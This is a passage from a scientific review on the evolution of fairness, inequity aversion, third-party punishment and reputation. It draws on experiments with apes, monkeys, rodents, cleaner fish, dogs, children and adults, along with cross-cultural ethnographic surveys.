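Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, gave six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo a standard token exchange, followed by the same test. In the exchange, the bonobos refused more often when they got carrot or apple and their partner got a grape. In the new data combined with data from an earlier experiment, the odds of completing an exchange were 3.25 times higher when rewards were equal. Refusals were rare, though, at 57 of 1,138 trials in the new data.

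The bonobos refused most when a machine delivered better food to a partner, which fits inequity aversion rather than social disappointment. But when a person delivered the food, having a partner present did not increase refusals, even though the token exchange had also used a person. Radovanović and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Only three bonobos took part in the machine condition. The team also had to repeat the sessions without a partner because of a fault in the procedure, so all three had already done the sessions with a partner by then. The experiment gives some support to inequity aversion in bonobos, but a larger group could easily overturn that result.

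### Brosnan's case for a shared origin

Brosnan (2023), in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*, argues that animals notice more than these experiments show. A monkey can protest only by giving up food, so the test misses any monkey that dislikes the division but still wants the cucumber. Children often accept a smaller reward and complain about it, and dogs that accept worse food later spend less time with the experimenter and the other dog. This argument is plausible, but it also makes the claim harder to refute. The meta-analysis did detect an effect of seeing better food, so the method was sensitive enough to pick up some reluctance.

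Her other argument is based on which species object to getting less than a partner. Capuchins, chimpanzees, bonobos and macaques cooperate widely with unrelated partners, and at least some studies of each have found that they object. Orangutans, gorillas and most squirrel monkeys cooperate less and do not seem to object. Since two great apes lack the reaction, Brosnan concludes that apes did not all inherit it, and that it evolved separately in cooperative species because it helped them avoid partners who take more than their share. Marmosets and other species in which both parents raise the young are an exception, since they cooperate closely but mostly do not protest. She suggests that for them, a larger share of food is not worth losing a mate.

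Ritov and colleagues reply that the effect was absent even when they restricted the analysis to species that had reportedly shown it, all of which are cooperative. They also point out that the cooperation hypothesis came from the same experiments, so those experiments are a poor test of it. The machine tests suggest that bonobos have the reaction and chimpanzees lack it. Radovanović and colleagues take this difference between close relatives as a sign of convergence, but it could also be the result of small samples, with nine animals of one species and six of the other.

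There is very little evidence that animals object to getting more than a partner, and so far all of it comes from chimpanzees. In the 2010 experiment, chimpanzees were more likely to refuse a grape if their partner got something worse than if both got grapes. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) proposed that this objection evolved later than the objection to getting less, because an individual that depends on its partners benefits from preventing their protests.

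### Ultimatum games with apes

The ultimatum game is a better test of the Fehr–Schmidt model, because refusing can remove the inequality. Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello adapted it for chimpanzees in 2007. One chimpanzee chose between two trays with different divisions of ten raisins and pulled the one it chose halfway. The other could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both ate, or leave it. Proposers did not favour fair divisions, and responders accepted almost any offer that gave them something. In the model, a chimpanzee that accepts 2 raisins out of 10 has an *α* below 1/3, and may have no dislike of inequality. In 2012 Ingrid Kaiser and colleagues let proposers steal from the other animal's share. Both chimpanzees and bonobos stole, and responders still accepted every offer above zero.

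Darby Proctor, Brosnan, de Waal and others reported the opposite in 2013, at least for proposers. Chimpanzees chose between a token for an equal split and one that favoured the chooser. They picked the equal split more often when the partner had to cooperate by passing the token on than when the partner had no say. Young children behaved similarly. Critics objected that no responder ever refused, so the proposers had no reason to fear a refusal. In *Reply to Henrich and Silk* (2013), Proctor and colleagues acknowledged that they had never trained the animals to refuse, but did not think this invalidated the result. The proposers may have learned to avoid annoying a partner, but the responders gave no sign of objecting to a bad offer, which limits what the experiment can show.

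The ape studies fit the formula badly. Under the formula, refusing makes sense in an ultimatum game but is pointless in a token exchange. Yet chimpanzees accept poor offers in ultimatum games and sometimes refuse poor food in token exchanges. Something other than a wish to reduce inequality must explain at least some of their refusals. People all over the world behave differently from chimpanzees in ultimatum games, though their offers vary. In a study of 15 small-scale societies, the lowest average offer was 26% of the total, among the Machiguenga of Peru.

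### When children begin to object

Children start to expect fair division before they will give up something of their own to achieve it. According to *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference*, infants of 15 to 19 months look longer when someone gives two recipients unequal shares. Looking longer usually indicates surprise, so the infants seem to expect others to receive equal shares, but this does not show that they think the shares ought to be equal.

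In a typical test of how children respond to unfair shares, one child can accept or reject a division of sweets with another child. If the child rejects it, both get nothing. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013) reported in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* that children start to reject getting less at about age 4 and getting more at about 8. Peter Blake, McAuliffe and others then ran the test in seven societies. They reported in 2015 that children in all seven came to reject getting less, but only those in Canada, the United States and Uganda came to reject getting more. The objection to getting less therefore looks like the better candidate for an innate drive. The objection to getting more seems to depend heavily on what children learn, although children in the other four societies may develop it later.

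Some children dislike having more than others more strongly than the Fehr–Schmidt model allows. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, found that Finnish children aged 5 to 8 preferred throwing an item away to keeping more than someone else. Throwing away one unit reduces the child's share by 1 and narrows the gap by 1, so in the model it is worthwhile only if *β* is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out as implausible. The children may have been following a rule of equal shares or trying to look fair.

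Disappointment plays some part in people's refusals too. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people also reject a worse share when nobody else's payoff is at stake, though less often than when another person gets more. A person who rejects a bad offer may feel the same frustration as a capuchin given cucumber, while also comparing their share with someone else's.

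### Rodents and brain circuits

Few experiments have tested rodents. In 2016 Lina Oberliessen and colleagues let rats choose between an option that rewarded them and a partner equally and one that gave the partner more. The rats tended to prefer the equal option. As in the capuchin pulling tasks, this choice reduced the inequality, but the rats gave up nothing by making it, so a slight preference would be enough to explain the result. Shigeru Watanabe (2015) confined mice in narrow tubes and measured the rise in their body temperature, a sign of stress. Their temperature rose least when their cage mates were also confined and most when the cage mates were running free. That could be a reaction to inequality, but a confined mouse might also find the activity around it stressful.

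Researchers know more about what happens in the brain when people reject unfair offers. In 2003 Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned people as they decided whether to accept offers in an ultimatum game. Low offers increased activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex that tracks bodily states such as pain and disgust, and the increase was greater for offers that people then rejected. The scans cannot show whether the insula caused the rejections. In 2006 Daria Knoch and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the side of the frontal lobe. People then accepted more low offers, although they still rated them as unfair. Judging an offer unfair and acting on that judgement therefore depend on at least partly different processes.

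No one has found a circuit for inequity aversion in an animal. The closest candidate is in the striatum. Raymundo Báez-Mendoza and colleagues (2016) recorded from neurons there while two macaques sat across a table and received equal or unequal amounts of juice. Some neurons changed their firing when the monkey got less than its partner, and some when it got more. Brain scans have also shown that the human striatum responds differently to money for oneself and money for another person depending on who is richer. The macaque neurons could provide the comparison that inequity aversion needs, or they could just register what the other monkey gets. To find out, researchers would first need a task in which macaques reliably object to a smaller share, and then they would have to test whether silencing the neurons stops the objections.

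## Third-party punishment in humans and great apes

In second-party punishment, a victim imposes a cost on the individual who wronged it, as when a responder rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game. People also punish on behalf of strangers, which is called third-party punishment when the punisher is an unaffected bystander. Third-party punishment is harder to explain because the bystander seems to gain nothing. Some researchers think that large groups of strangers could not cooperate without it.

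Several other behaviours can look like third-party punishment from the outside.

| Behaviour | What happens | Great ape example | Human example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation (second-party punishment) | The victim acts against the wrongdoer | A dominant chimpanzee destroys food that another chimpanzee stole from it | A player rejects a mean offer |
| Support for kin or allies | A relative or friend takes one side in a fight | A chimpanzee joins an ally's attack on a rival | A murdered man's brothers take revenge |
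| Policing | A bystander stops a fight without taking sides | A male chimpanzee runs between two fighters | A teacher separates two pupils |
| Third-party punishment | An unaffected bystander imposes a cost on the wrongdoer | Disputed | A player pays to fine a stranger who cheated another stranger |

Retaliation is widespread among animals. Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, cite the brown-headed cowbird as an example. It lays its eggs in other birds' nests and may destroy the whole nest if the owners throw its egg out. Third-party punishment is much harder to establish. Male cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, attack their female partners for biting a client, but a male may just be trying to keep the client.

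### The trapdoor experiment

Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tested 13 chimpanzees, who took turns as victim, thief and actor. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged* describes the set-up. The three animals sat in separate cages around a central space, where they could see but not touch one another. A theft trial had four steps:

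1. The victim moved five sliders on a transparent puzzle box until the food inside dropped to the bottom.
2. The experimenter opened a flap that let the victim reach the food, and another that gave the thief a rope.
3. The thief could pull the rope and drag the food away from the victim.
4. The actor had a rope too, which opened a trapdoor in front of the thief's cage and dropped the food out of reach.

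The actor could never get the food, so pulling the rope to open the trapdoor only deprived the thief. In the control trials, the experimenter moved the food to the thief's cage or to an empty one, or the thief took food without depriving the victim. A chimpanzee that punishes theft should open the trapdoor most often after a real theft.

The actors did not seem to punish thefts from other chimpanzees. They collapsed the trapdoor about 20% of the time after such a theft, much the same as in the controls, according to psychologist Robert Kurzban in *Immoralistic Chimps*. Dominant actors punished no more than subordinate ones, and actors punished no more when the victim was a close relative. The researchers also ran trials with two animals, in which the victim controlled the trapdoor. Dominant chimpanzees collapsed it about 40% of the time when a subordinate stole their food. Subordinates hesitated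 to do the same to a dominant thief, according to the Times Colonist article *Chimps offer study in crime and punishment*.

The two-animal trials show that the chimpanzees understood the trapdoor and would use it against a thief, but not why a bystander left it alone. De Waal told National Geographic that a behaviour may fail to appear for many reasons besides lacking the capacity for it. He said chimpanzees rarely get the chance to remove another's food without obtaining it themselves. Earlier experiments had also suggested that chimpanzees do not help spontaneously or imitate, but better experiments later found that they do both. De Waal wanted to see what people would do in the same apparatus without instructions.

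Keith Jensen, one of Riedl's co-authors, replied that if chimpanzees punish on behalf of others, it is odd that researchers see so little of it. His point carries some weight because it applies to everyday behaviour as well as to a single experimental apparatus. The primatologist Carel van Schaik suggested in Scienceline's *Chimpanzee justice* (2012) that a stolen meal may be too minor to provoke a bystander. Researchers cannot stage serious violence, but they have shown chimpanzees videos of infanticide, which the animals watched for longer than videos of displays towards adults. Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022), in *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, thinks they watched longer out of curiosity, because only one chimpanzee reliably became agitated.

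Some evidence suggests that chimpanzees do engage in third-party punishment. Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes an experiment by Malini Suchak, de Waal and others, in which a group of chimpanzees could work together for food. In 94 hour-long sessions, the researchers saw 14 cases of a third chimpanzee, usually a high-ranking one, intervening in a dispute. These are the best candidates for third-party punishment in apes, but they are rare, and a dominant animal in an open group may drive off a freeloader for its own reasons, such as wanting the place at the apparatus.

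Chimpanzees may also enjoy seeing someone punished. In *Preschool children and chimpanzees incur costs to watch punishment of antisocial others*, Mendes, Steinbeis and colleagues had chimpanzees interact with a helpful person and an unhelpful one, then showed them each person being punished. The chimpanzees made more effort to keep watching when the unhelpful person was punished. But that person had wronged them directly, so the finding concerns revenge rather than third-party punishment. Apes also seem to retaliate less than people do. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023) found that great apes withheld food from a partner that had withheld food from them, but less often than four-year-old children did.

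### Policing in chimpanzees and macaques

Chimpanzees do break up fights between others. Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, observed 11 chimpanzees at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland, for 586 hours. The group was unsettled because three adult females had just joined it and a young male was displacing the alpha male. The researchers counted an intervention as policing only if the bystander did not direct aggression at one side in particular, so their definition excludes punishment.

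Two males, Ces and Dig, policed 69 of the 438 conflicts, and no other individual policed any. In 31 cases the male walked up to the fighters, and in most of the others he ran between them. Sixty of the interventions ended the fight at once, and the fighters turned on the male only once.

Policing might keep the group stable, hold back a male's rivals or persuade new females to stay. Ces and Dig intervened in fights between males, between females and between the sexes, and were much more likely to intervene when more than two animals were involved. This best fits the stability explanation, although Dig tended to intervene more in fights between males, which could have helped his own rank. The team also examined records from three other zoos. At Basel, the top two males policed 6% of conflicts. At Arnhem the rate was 2.7% in unstable periods and 0.8% in calm ones, and at Chester it was 0.2%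 and zero. High-ranking females also policed at Arnhem and Chester, as expected if policing keeps the group stable.

Some of the gap between Gossau and the other zoos comes from how the researchers counted. The Arnhem and Chester figures include only physical interventions, and without passive approaches the Gossau rate falls from 16% to about 9%. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that policing may express "community concern". Kurzban doubted this in *Impartial Chimps?*, asking whether a chimpanzee would turn on a close ally who had hurt someone else. At Gossau, friendship or kinship with the fighters had no detectable effect on whether the males stepped in, but with only 69 cases the study could easily have missed an effect. Separating a friend from an opponent also risks less than punishing the friend.

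Rhesus macaques that intervene in others' conflicts usually take sides. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, recorded nearly 18,000 conflicts in seven captive groups of 108 to 197 monkeys. The interventions they list by type add up to 5,045 (the total of 5,485 in their text seems to count the impartial ones twice). The intervener backed kin in 47% of these, an unrelated monkey that outranked its opponent in 29%, and an unrelated monkey that ranked below its opponent in 15%. The other 9% were impartial.

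They argue that backing an unrelated subordinate is also a form of policing, since the intervener gained no obvious advantage in rank and, outside the mating season, no better chance of mating. Groups with more of this support had less severe aggression, and groups with more impartial intervention had fewer wounds. Both results are correlations across only seven groups. A monkey that helps the weaker side is also not necessarily punishing a wrongdoer, because the subordinate may have started the fight.

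### Punishing for strangers in the laboratory

In 2004 Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher designed an experiment to measure third-party punishment in people. One player, the dictator, had 100 points and could give any number of them to a recipient who had none. A bystander with 50 points saw the result and could give up points to punish the dictator, who lost three points for each one the bystander gave up. Almost two-thirds of the bystanders punished dictators who gave away less than half, and they punished more as the gift got smaller. Victims who could punish the dictator themselves punished much more heavily than bystanders did.

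A bystander might punish because the dictator broke a rule of fair sharing, but the Fehr–Schmidt model allows another explanation. With three players, the model averages a person's gaps with the other two. Suppose the dictator keeps everything and the bystander spends one point. The bystander falls from 50 to 49 and the dictator from 100 to 97. The gap between them shrinks by 2, and the bystander's lead over the recipient shrinks by 1. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if

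*α* + *β*/2 > 1,

where *α* is the dislike of being behind and *β* the dislike of being ahead. A bystander who simply resented the dictator's extra money could punish without any concern for the recipient.

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough reported in 2013 that this kind of resentment may be common. When they removed features of earlier designs that they thought encouraged people to punish, victims still punished unfair players but witnesses did not, and the witnesses reported more envy than moral anger. In that experiment people behaved much like Riedl's chimpanzees. Other experiments do find third-party punishment, so the question is still open, but the result shows how much the human evidence depends on experimental design.

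People also punish for reasons other than teaching the offender a lesson. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014), one player entrusted money to another, who could send some back or keep it. A bystander could then pay to punish the second player. In some trials the second player would not find out about the punishment, so it could not deter them. Bystanders punished less in those trials, but they still punished unfair players more than fair ones.

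Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, looked for early signs of such punishment in eight-month-olds. Each infant learned that looking at either of two shapes on a screen made a stone fall and crush that shape. The infant then watched one shape with eyes hit another, and could again look at either one. In the first group of 24 infants, the odds of looking at the aggressor roughly doubled after the attack.

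That first result was weak, with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data, of only about 2.5 in favour of a change. In a second group of 24, the Bayes factor was 24, which is strong evidence. Three control experiments showed no reliable change when the object fell softly, when looking controlled the stone only half the time, or when the shapes had no eyes and did not move by themselves. The last control was inconclusive.

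The infants seem to have wanted something bad to happen to the aggressor, but they only had to look, whereas adults in the games give up money. Kanakogi and colleagues cite experiments in which six-year-olds gave up their own resources to punish unfairness to someone else. Given the choice, though, young children would rather return a stolen item to its owner than take it from the thief. Researchers could try the gaze test on chimpanzees, which would allow a fairer comparison with infants than Riedl's apparatus does.

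### How common it is in small societies

Most participants in such experiments are students in rich countries. In 2006 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. In the third-party game, a bystander could give up a fifth of their money to take three times that amount from a player who had divided money unfairly. In every population some bystanders were willing to pay to punish, and more so when the division was less equal, but the amount of punishment varied considerably between populations. Frank Marlowe and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that third-party punishment was stronger in larger, more complex societies. If it had been essential to the small groups in which humans evolved, we might expect it to be stronger in smaller societies.

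Some anthropologists doubt that, outside experiments, people in small societies often punish offences against others. Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield examined 444 offences among the Mentawai, farmers in Indonesia, and reported in 2022 that no third party had directly punished any of them. Victims usually demanded payment, and outsiders such as shamans and elders acted as mediators, a role closer to policing than to punishment.

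A later, broader survey by Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues suggests the opposite. For their 2026 manuscript, *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, they searched ethnographies of 60 largely nonindustrial societies for descriptions of offences and punishment. At least two people independently coded each of 3,961 passages. A society counted as having a type of punishment if at least two passages described it and two coders agreed on each.

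| Type of punishment | Societies with evidence of it | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second-party | 67.2% | 57.3–76.2% |
| Third-party, any kind | 94.1% | 88.5–97.4% |
| Third-party, for the wider community | 92.9% | 87.1–96.7% |
| Third-party, for kin | 39.0% | 29.2–49.5% |
| Third-party, for friends or allies | 8.6% | 4.3–15.0% |

It would be surprising if people in a third of societies never retaliated for themselves. The low figure probably reflects what ethnographers record, since a public trial is easier to notice than private revenge. The search terms also included categories such as sanctions and the execution of justice, which should turn up organised punishment more often than personal retaliation. Garfield and colleagues acknowledge that ethnographies favour public events and that a practice may have existed even if ethnographers did not mention it.

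The type of punishment varied with social organisation. Each society was scored for differentiation, the degree to which it had specialised occupations and political institutions. Passages about societies one standard deviation higher in differentiation had 27% lower odds of describing second-party punishment. They also had about 20% higher odds of describing punishment on behalf of the wider community, though the interval for that estimate just included no effect. Punishment on behalf of kin appeared more often where kinship ties were strong, but this result was also somewhat uncertain.

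Part of the disagreement with sceptics is about definitions. The manuscript counts fines, beatings, ridicule and exclusion as third-party punishment when anyone except the victim imposes them, including courts and relatives. In preliminary coding of 1,176 passages on punishment for the community, about 38% described formal institutions and 27% did not; the rest were mixed or unclear. Among the Mbuti of the Congo Basin, for example, a whole camp might ridicule or shun an offender. Such punishment is usually collective and approved by the community, and the survey could not measure what participants sacrificed by taking part. The survey is therefore good evidence that people almost everywhere organise punishment, but much weaker evidence that individuals will step in alone when doing so requires a sacrifice.

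### Punishing to earn a good name

Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand proposed in 2016 that bystanders can recover the cost of punishing because it makes others trust them. Let *r* be the benefit of being trusted, *c*ₜ the net cost of punishing for a trustworthy person, and *c*ₑ the net cost for someone who would exploit that trust. In its simplest form, the signal is reliable when

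*c*ₜ < *r* < *c*ₑ.

Punishing then benefits trustworthy people on balance, but not exploiters. This could be because whatever makes honesty worthwhile for some people, such as long-term relationships, may also reward them for deterring selfishness.

A two-stage experiment tested whether punishing selfish people is a sign of trustworthiness. A player could first pay to punish someone who had refused to share with a third person. Another player then learned what the first had done and decided how much money to entrust to them. Players who had punished were entrusted with more money than those who had not, and they returned more of it. When players could help the victim instead, they punished less, and punishing became a weaker sign of trustworthiness.

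People punish less when nobody seems to be watching, but they still do it. Kurzban and colleagues found in 2007 that participants spent more on punishment when the experimenter or other players would know about it. Jordan and Rand argued in 2020 that people who punish anonymously are following habits suited to ordinary life, where somebody usually finds out. That is plausible, but it makes the signalling account harder to refute, since the account can then explain punishment with or without an audience.

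Punishment can bring a reputational benefit and still be sincerely motivated. A person may feel real anger at a stranger's cruelty because ancestors who showed such anger won more trust. Alternatively, people may have no special drive to punish and instead learn that punishing wins approval. In a specification, the first possibility would require a drive with its own trigger and output, while the second would require only a desire for esteem and the ability to learn.

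### Does it need an instinct of its own?

Riedl and colleagues concluded that third-party punishment may have evolved in the human line after it separated from that of the chimpanzees. With only these two species, the simplest history is one gain in the human line. An earlier gain followed by a loss in chimpanzees would take two changes, so the preference for the simpler history rests on a difference of one change and on a negative result from 13 chimpanzees. A 2024 paper, *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model*, claims something similar in male rats. Watching a fight might make a rat more aggressive in general, so researchers would have to show that the rats single out wrongdoers before the finding could count as evidence of a much older origin.

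Even if chimpanzees lack third-party punishment, people might not have a dedicated instinct for it. Reading is also found only in humans, and nobody thinks it has its own drive. Punishing on behalf of others could come from older drives that humans extend to more cases. People retaliate, defend their friends and dislike getting less than others, and language lets them hear about offences they did not see. In Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit, an enemy's pain is pleasant. A bystander who came to regard a cruel stranger as an enemy would therefore enjoy seeing them suffer, without needing a separate drive to enforce rules. The chimpanzees that worked to watch an unhelpful person being punished also fit this idea.

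The infant experiments are the best evidence for a dedicated instinct to punish, since eight-month-olds have had little time to learn about reputation or law. But the infants might just have come to dislike the aggressor. If people had such an instinct, we would expect them to pay to punish even when they didn't dislike the offender, felt no envy and had no audience. The experiments so far have not isolated that case, and Pedersen's witnesses, who felt envy and still did not punish, make such an instinct look less likely.

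### Brain areas

Brain scans show that punishing on behalf of others engages much of the same brain circuitry as punishing for oneself. In 2004 Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned people who could punish a partner for betraying their trust, and found activity in the striatum when the punishment would cost the partner money. Alexander Strobel and colleagues reported in 2011 that punishing as a victim and punishing as a bystander both activated the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. This fits the idea that people find punishment satisfying in both roles, though activity in this region can also reflect effort or surprise.

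Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 16 people while they judged how much punishment fictional offenders deserved. The right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when the offender was fully responsible than when the offender had an excuse, such as coercion. Activity in the amygdala and some other areas rose with the severity of the punishment people chose. In 2015 Buckholtz and others disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic pulses. People then chose milder punishments, but their ratings of blame did not change. Similarly, Knoch's participants had accepted offers they still considered unfair.

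These studies concern the cortex, striatum and amygdala, which all belong to the Learning Subsystem in Byrnes's scheme. That would fit the idea that people learn whom to punish, but standard scans are poor at detecting activity in small cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the studies could have missed an innate trigger there.

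## Reputation tracking and audience effects across species

Bystanders who punish a selfish player can win other people's trust, but only if those people notice the punishment, remember it and later treat the punisher differently. An animal might track others' behavior in this way without understanding that others track its own. Researchers have used "reputation" for both abilities and for several in between. The table lists four of them, from least to most demanding.

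| Capacity | What the animal does | What a test has to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct experience | Prefers partners that have treated it well | A preference for a place or object that it links with food |
| Eavesdropping | Prefers partners that it has only watched dealing with others | A return to the spot where it saw something good happen |
| Audience effect | Behaves differently when another individual is watching | Excitement or distraction caused by company of any kind |
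| Impression management | Changes its behaviour in order to change what the watcher thinks of it | A learned habit that happens to pay, or fear of punishment |

Chimpanzees can learn from direct experience which partners collaborate well. In a 2006 experiment by Alicia Melis, Brian Hare and Michael Tomasello, chimpanzees that needed a partner to obtain food preferred the one that had already proved the better collaborator.

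Hamilton and Lind (2016), in *Audience effects*, reserve the term for changes in behaviour that occur because someone is watching, or because a person believes so. Cockroaches also behave differently when another cockroach is nearby, but general excitement could be a simpler explanation. People react differently to someone who is watching them than to someone who is present but not watching. A full test on an animal would therefore compare its behaviour alone, with a companion that cannot see it, and with a companion that can. None of the animal studies below includes all three conditions.

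### When a good record pays

Reputation matters to theories of cooperation because it allows indirect reciprocity, in which an individual that helps one partner receives help from another. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled a population in which everyone helps everyone else except known cheats, and helping costs the helper *c* and gives the recipient a larger benefit *b*. They found that this cooperation can last only if *q*, the probability of knowing another individual's record, is greater than *c*/*b*.

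Over one turn as helper and one as recipient, a helper surrounded by other helpers gains *b* − *c*. A cheat pays nothing and receives help only from those who do not know its record, so it gains (1 − *q*) × *b* on average. Helping is the better policy if *b* − *c* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *b*, which simplifies to

*q* > *c* / *b*.

Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4. To keep cheating from spreading, individuals must know one another's records more than a quarter of the time. If they know these records 40% of the time, a helper gains 3 and a cheat gains 2.4. If they know them only 10% of the time, the helper still gains 3 but the cheat gains 3.6, so cheating spreads.

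The condition applies only where helpers are already common. A lone helper among cheats would help every stranger whose record it did not know and get nothing back, so the formula cannot explain how the system starts. The simplest version is also flawed because an observer who sees a helper refuse to help a known cheat may take the helper for a cheat, unless the observer also knows the cheat's record.

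An animal usually has to see an event to know about it, whereas people can hear about it from someone else. Gossip can therefore raise *q* far above the level that watching alone would allow, and it may sustain indirect reciprocity in groups where most dealings have no witness. The formula doesn't require helpers to know that they have a reputation, only that others eavesdrop and act on what they see.

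### Cleaner fish

Cleaner fish eat parasites off other fish, called clients, but the bluestreak cleaner wrasse prefers the mucus that protects a client's skin. In *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) explain that clients that live nearby tend to chase a cleaner that bites them, while clients from further away can switch to another cleaner. Visiting clients also watch the cleaner at work and invite it to inspect them only if it behaves well.

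Client fish watch cleaner fish because it helps them find a good cleaner, and once they watch, a cleaner gains by behaving well in front of them. Bshary and Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, treat this as a first step towards indirect reciprocity. Ana Pinto, Bshary, Grutter and a colleague tested both behaviours in 2011. Clients avoided cleaners that they had seen biting, and cleaners cooperated more when other clients were present. According to the University of Queensland's *One bite can destroy reputation* (2011), Grutter described this as the first demonstration that an audience can influence how much a non-human animal cooperates.

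The cleaners in that experiment adjusted their behaviour at once, without training. But Scientific American's *Good cleaners* points out that they were caught in the wild and had probably learned to do so beforehand.

An earlier experiment shows how they could have learned it. In *Fishy Reputations*, Milius describes how researchers replaced the clients with plates of fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners much prefer. If a fish ate a prawn from one plate, the researchers took away a second plate nearby. Fish trained on this rule ate more flakes when the second plate was there than when they had only one plate, and more than untrained fish did.

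A plastic plate cannot form an opinion of a cleaner fish, so a cleaner tested with plates only has to learn that a bite taken near a second source of food makes that food disappear. It can learn this through ordinary reward and loss. Young cleaners can even learn the lesson from others. In *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, they ate more of the food they liked less after watching adults deal with model clients that fled when cheated.

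Cleaners' behavior also varies with local conditions. Binning and colleagues cite evidence that cleaners from reefs with few cleaners and clients usually show no audience effect, even in laboratory tests where it would benefit them. The researchers injected cleaners from a crowded reef and a quiet one with cortisol, a stress hormone that signals a need for energy. Those from the crowded reef stroked small clients with their fins more often, which can attract larger fish, and bit large clients more than small ones. Those from the quiet reef mainly bit more, especially the small clients.

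Binning and colleagues suggest that fish could learn the pattern seen on the crowded reef without understanding what others think, although it looks like deception, with good service to a small fish as the bait. The evidence is limited because the study compared only two sites and the result for stroking was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

Cleaner fish and humans almost certainly evolved audience effects separately, since their lineages split more than 400 million years ago and the fish respond to clients of other species. Studying the fish can therefore help explain what audience effects are for, but not how the human brain produces them.

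### Judging others by watching them

Researchers have looked for eavesdropping in few kinds of animals. A 2016 review, *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring*, lists experiments on primates, dogs and cleaner fish but none on rodents.

In *Do dogs eavesdrop on human interactions in a helping situation?* (Jim, Marshall-Pescini and Range, 2020), 42 pet dogs watched a person ask two others to open a box of food. One helped and the other refused. For half of the dogs, the two people then swapped places. When the dogs later faced a box they could not open, they looked first at the helper only if she had stayed in the same place. When both people offered food, the dogs chose at random. The dogs seem to have remembered a place more than a person, which casts doubt on earlier studies that did not swap positions.

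Results from apes are mixed. Jim and colleagues summarise three studies in which apes watched a person beg for food from someone generous and from someone who refused. Chimpanzees preferred the generous person in two of them. In the third, they did so only after the researchers replaced the human beggar with a chimpanzee, and they may have learned the preference during the test. Orangutans preferred the generous person in one of two studies, and bonobos did so in neither. In a later experiment by Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare, bonobos favoured an individual that had hindered another over one that had helped.

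Infants may be less reliable at judging others by how they treat third parties than psychologists once thought. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants as young as six months preferred a puppet that had helped another puppet to one that had hindered it. But when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, infants chose the helper about half the time, as they would by chance.

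Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, studied whether chimpanzees perceive kindness as people do, regardless of how they then act on it. Four chimpanzees at Basel Zoo and 16 students watched silent clips of about five seconds, in which one individual groomed, played with, hit or otherwise acted on another. The last frame stayed on the screen, and the subject touched one of the two individuals. The chimpanzees got food whichever one they chose. Another 30 people rated most of the clips on a six-point scale for how much the actor had benefited the other.

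For each extra point on the scale, subjects were about 2.7 percentage points more likely to touch the actor. Chimpanzees and people did not clearly differ. The best estimate was that chimpanzees were 3.6 percentage points less likely to touch the actor, but the 90% interval ran from 16 percentage points less likely to 11 more likely, so a sizeable difference in either direction is possible.

The subjects chose between an actor and the individual it acted on, never between a helper and a bully. They may have been avoiding aggressive actors rather than seeking kind ones, and they were also drawn to whichever figure moved more. The students showed no strong preference for kind actors either, which surprised the researchers and suggests that touching a screen is a weak measure of what people think of someone. The study supports a shared sensitivity to kind and unkind acts, but it doesn't show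 that chimpanzees use what they see to choose partners, which eavesdropping requires.

### Children and chimpanzees under observation

*Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations* (Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello, 2012) is the most direct comparison of how children and chimpanzees behave when watched. Engelmann and colleagues gave 96 five-year-olds a sheet to fill with stickers. Some children were one sticker short and could steal one from a set meant for another child. Others had one to spare, which they could keep or leave for the next child. In each task, half of the children were alone, and an unfamiliar child of about six watched the other half.

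The chimpanzees could pull a rope attached to a platform of food. Pulling it either moved the food away from a low-ranking female or brought it within her reach. A high-ranking male watched in half of the sessions and was absent from the rest. In all sessions, a screen hid the female from the chimpanzee at the rope.

| Task | Watched | Unwatched | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children stealing | 4% | 24% | 0.02 |
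| Children helping | 28% | 11% | 0.07 |
| Chimpanzees stealing | 20% | 23% | 0.50 |
| Chimpanzees helping | 34% | 36% | 0.47 |

Children stole much less when watched. They also seemed to share more, but that result was not significant by the usual standard, even with a one-tailed test. The 14 chimpanzees behaved the same way whether or not they were watched.

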